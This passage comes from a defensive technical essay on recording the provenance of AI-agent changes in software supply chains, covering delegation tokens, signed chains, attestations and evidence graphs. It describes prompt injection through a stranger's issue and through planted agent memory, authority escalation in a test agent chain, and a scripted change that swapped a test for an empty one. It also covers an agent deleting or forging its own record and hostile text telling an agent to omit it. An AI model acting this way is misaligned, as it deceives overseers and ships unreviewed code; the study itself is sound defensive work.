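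Automatic merging can also be a real endorsement, within limits. Suppose a job regenerates the table of month names and merges the agent's version only if the two match exactly. The maintainers who wrote that rule have effectively endorsed any file that passes, because the comparison is enough to show whether the file is right.

Passing tests are much weaker evidence than a review, because the agent that made the change may also have written the tests. If a bot merges the change because its tests passed, and later jobs treat the result as reviewed, the merge hides the change's origin. The bot in Spring Security's workflow did this on even weaker evidence, merging changes based on the name of the last account to touch them.

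Some projects will still want automatic merging, which may be reasonable for a website or an experimental branch. They can merge the change but leave its level at "none", so the code can be tested but can't reach a release until someone reads it. GitHub's filter can't support this because it gives everything on the default branch the highest level.

Text can lose its origin in the same way, such as when a trusted bot quotes a stranger's issue. An agent's saved memory is even riskier because it can carry a stranger's sentence into an unrelated task weeks later. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were sometimes easier to mislead through memory than directly, because they treated a planted entry as established fact.

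### Tokens that carry the chain

If one service calls another while the first is still running, a token can carry the earlier identities along. The "act" claim from OAuth token exchange can contain another "act" claim. Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to run some tests, the agent calls a test service, and the test service calls a storage service. The storage service could receive this:

```
"sub": "ana",
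"act": { "sub": "test-service",
         "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" } }
```

The outer "act" names the current caller, and the inner one names the agent before it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses this method for company agents, adding one level for each further hop. According to the paper, the server should check that Ana's original token was meant for the agent, but administrators often set it to check that the token was meant for the gateway, which is the destination of only the new token.

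Nested claims record the chain but do not limit the permissions passed along it. *Bounded Agents* points out that the standard does not require the infrastructure to reduce permissions at each hop, so the third program in a chain can have the same permissions as the first.

Transaction tokens are designed for calls between services within one organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that preserves the user's identity, the program's identity and the authorisation details from the first request to the last. It is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The group has agreed on the text and aims to submit it for final review in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed an extension for AI agents, but that individual draft was set to expire on November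 23, 2026. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports an open-source implementation of the main draft. This shows that developers can build the system, but not how well it resists attack.

Two other designs have each party sign its own step. *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance, 2026), also an individual draft, starts with a person's signed authorisation and adds a signed entry for each agent. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent can pass on only part of its authority, and the verifier checks every signature from the last agent back to the original grant, and whether anyone has revoked a step. Both designs depend on signing, but few deployed agents sign their requests. *HDP* cites a 2025 index in which one of 30 agent systems did.

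In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a similar chain, in which a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent handled a fictional medical claim. Each agent signed its own request, and a separate record carried the original authority along the chain. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, impersonated senders and replayed requests. It accepted the attack that added a permission, because the path check covered only who was in the chain and in what order.

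In a separate test, all the agents protected the record of authority with one shared key, so the hospital's agent could raise the limit from €120 to €9,000 and produce a valid record of the new amount. In a pipeline built this way, the merge bot could turn permission to open a pull request into permission to publish. The person or service that grants the authority should sign the record with a private key that later parties in the chain don't have.

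The security checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time. That delay hardly matters for jobs that run for minutes. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the score of 14 out of 15 is weak evidence of how the checks would perform against others, and the two failures are more useful findings.

Even a perfect token would not have carried the stranger's name to the nightly build. These tokens record whose authority a program is using, and the stranger gave the agent text but no authority. The merge also does not call the build. The commit sits in the repository until the timer starts the build, and by then a short-lived token would have expired.

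### Records linked by digest

Stored changes need stored records. If each step signs an attestation that includes the digests of what it read and what it produced, a program can match one step's output to the next step's input. For the nightly package, with invented values, the links could be:

```
issue text a1...  ->  read in agent session 40
session 40        ->  commit c7...
commit c7...      ->  merged as e3..., no reviewer
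commit e3...      ->  package 9f...
```

Before publishing, the release job could follow these links back from the package and apply the propagation rule. It would reach the stranger's issue, find no endorsement on the way, and stop. A missing link has to count as "none", or an attacker could raise a change's level by deleting its record.

Today's packages can often be traced to a commit, because build provenance names it. SLSA's source records can cover the merge. The links from a commit to the agent's session and the text the agent read are mostly still proposals. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) suggests that the software running the agent should record the model, the tools and any human review. The hosting platform would then check for this record at each merge, build and release, and refuse changes without one.

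The date library's maintainers can build a rough version now. A small job could list the commits since the last nightly package, look up the pull request for each, and let the publishing job start only if a maintainer approved the final commit of every pull request. It wouldn't show what the agent had read, but it would stop the unreviewed Welsh change from being published.

### Evidence graphs

Under Hossen's authority sets, an approval ends when any file behind it changes. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, apply a similar idea to claims such as "the tests pass" or "a person approved this", which their tool stores in a graph. The tool links each claim to a digest of the code it is about and everything that code depends on. For modules that don't import each other in a circle, the calculation is:

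```
content(m) = digest of the files in module m
cone(m)    = digest of content(m) and cone(d),
             for every module d that m imports
```

A claim about a module is fresh as long as the module's cone digest hasn't changed since someone made the claim. Suppose the date library's parser imports the library's calendar module, which imports the month names. Changing the month names changes all three cone digests, so an old test result for the parser becomes stale. The result stays fresh if someone only edits an unrelated example.

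Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five public projects. Linking claims to the whole repository would have required checking every claim again. With cone digests, the share of claims that had to be checked again ranged from 7.9% in FastAPI, where most modules depend on one central package, to 81.9% in Gin, which has only seven modules. Linking each claim only to its own module required fewer checks but missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed another check. Cone digests can therefore save a lot of reviewing, but the amount depends on how the project is organised.

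A merge check then compares the claims with the project's requirements, without using a model. In 12 scripted scenarios, it blocked all nine attempts to cheat and passed the three honest changes. In one attempt, a script broke the code and replaced the test that would have caught the fault with an empty one. The remaining tests passed, and a careless reviewer accepted the result. The check still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before and no person had approved the drop.

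The same people designed the cheating and the checks, and no AI model took part, so the results show that the tool works as intended, but not that it stops a capable agent. *Assay* can also miss dependencies because it uses simple text patterns to find imports in most languages.

Its graph records who made and reviewed each claim, but it doesn't trace a change to the text that prompted it. The amount of review depends on how many modules a change can affect and how often people edit them. Under the default rules, edits to only eight of FastAPI's 195 modules would require a person's approval. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time for catching ordinary mistakes, but content downloaded from a stranger could end up in a module that doesn't require approval. To prevent this, a project would have to make the change's origin another reason for review.

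*Soei* (2026) describes a graph that comes closer to this, connecting agents, sessions, tasks and files with links such as "used" and "derived from". For each link the software inferred instead of observing, the graph includes a confidence score and the events behind the inference. A release rule should treat an inferred link as a reason to check, because a missing or wrong link could hide a stranger's involvement.

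| Carrier | Where it works | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "act" claims | Live calls between services | Published standard | Records the chain but doesn't narrow permissions |
| Transaction tokens | Live calls within one organisation | Working-group draft | An open-source implementation |
| Signed delegation chains | Live calls between agents | Individual drafts and research designs | A related prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks but let a key holder rewrite the authority |
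| Linked attestations | Stored commits and packages | Deployed for builds, mostly proposed for agent sessions | TanStack's malicious packages had valid build records |
| Evidence graphs | Claims about stored code | Research prototypes | *Assay* handled 12 scripted cases as intended |

### Private prompts and storage

A record detailed enough to find the stranger's sentence may also contain data that nobody meant to keep. Developers paste customer data and passwords into prompts, and a failed command can print a key in its error message. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log of a task, including the documents an agent retrieved, is itself an attractive target. By default, anyone who can read a repository can also read the logs of Copilot's cloud sessions, so a public project's logs are open to everyone.

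*Soei*'s ledger stores digests and disguised file paths instead of content, so an investigator can confirm that an agent used a certain file without the ledger revealing what was in it. A digest can't be turned back into text, so if someone deletes the original prompt, the chain will still show that the agent read something, but not what it said. An outsider can also guess a short prompt and check the guess against its digest, so the software should add a secret random value to the prompt before computing the digest.

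The maintainers could publish the digests and keep the prompts in a restricted store for as long as they support the release. After that period, or after a deletion request, they would no longer be able to explain some changes fully.

The links take little space. A full message in the test by Donno and colleagues took 3.87 kilobytes, so 10,000 a day would add up to about 14 gigabytes a year. The prompts and retrieved documents can be far larger, and searching a graph of them may be too slow for a check that runs before every action. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records for risky actions and summaries for the rest. This saves money, but the Welsh issue would have looked low-risk when it arrived, so a project should keep at least the digests for every task that can end in a code change.

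### Records an agent can alter

An agent that can edit its own record can remove any mention of the stranger from it. *Soei* makes this harder by including the digest of each event in the next one, so changing an old event invalidates every later digest. But an agent with write access to the whole file could recompute them, because the calculation uses no secret. Someone has to keep a copy of the latest digest where the agent can't change it.

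*Assay* signs each entry with a key, but Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read the key can forge the ledger. They recommend that the program carrying out the agent's commands hold the key, but their tool doesn't enforce this. On Ana's laptop, where the agent can often read the same files she can, a key in an ordinary file would give little protection.

The program that delivers the text to the model should write the record, whoever holds the key. An agent's own list of what it read may be incomplete, and a hostile issue could contain instructions to leave that issue off the list. On a server, the gateway between the agent and GitHub's data is a good place to write the record, since the text has to pass through it.

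Rashidi cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If a chain begins on Ana's laptop, later signatures therefore can't supply the verification missing from its first step. The release job can treat her push as an endorsement by a named maintainer if she has read what the agent wrote. If the agent pushed without her looking, the safest level for the change is "none", but GitHub can't distinguish the two cases. For a release, the maintainers can solve this problem by having Ben review the change as well.
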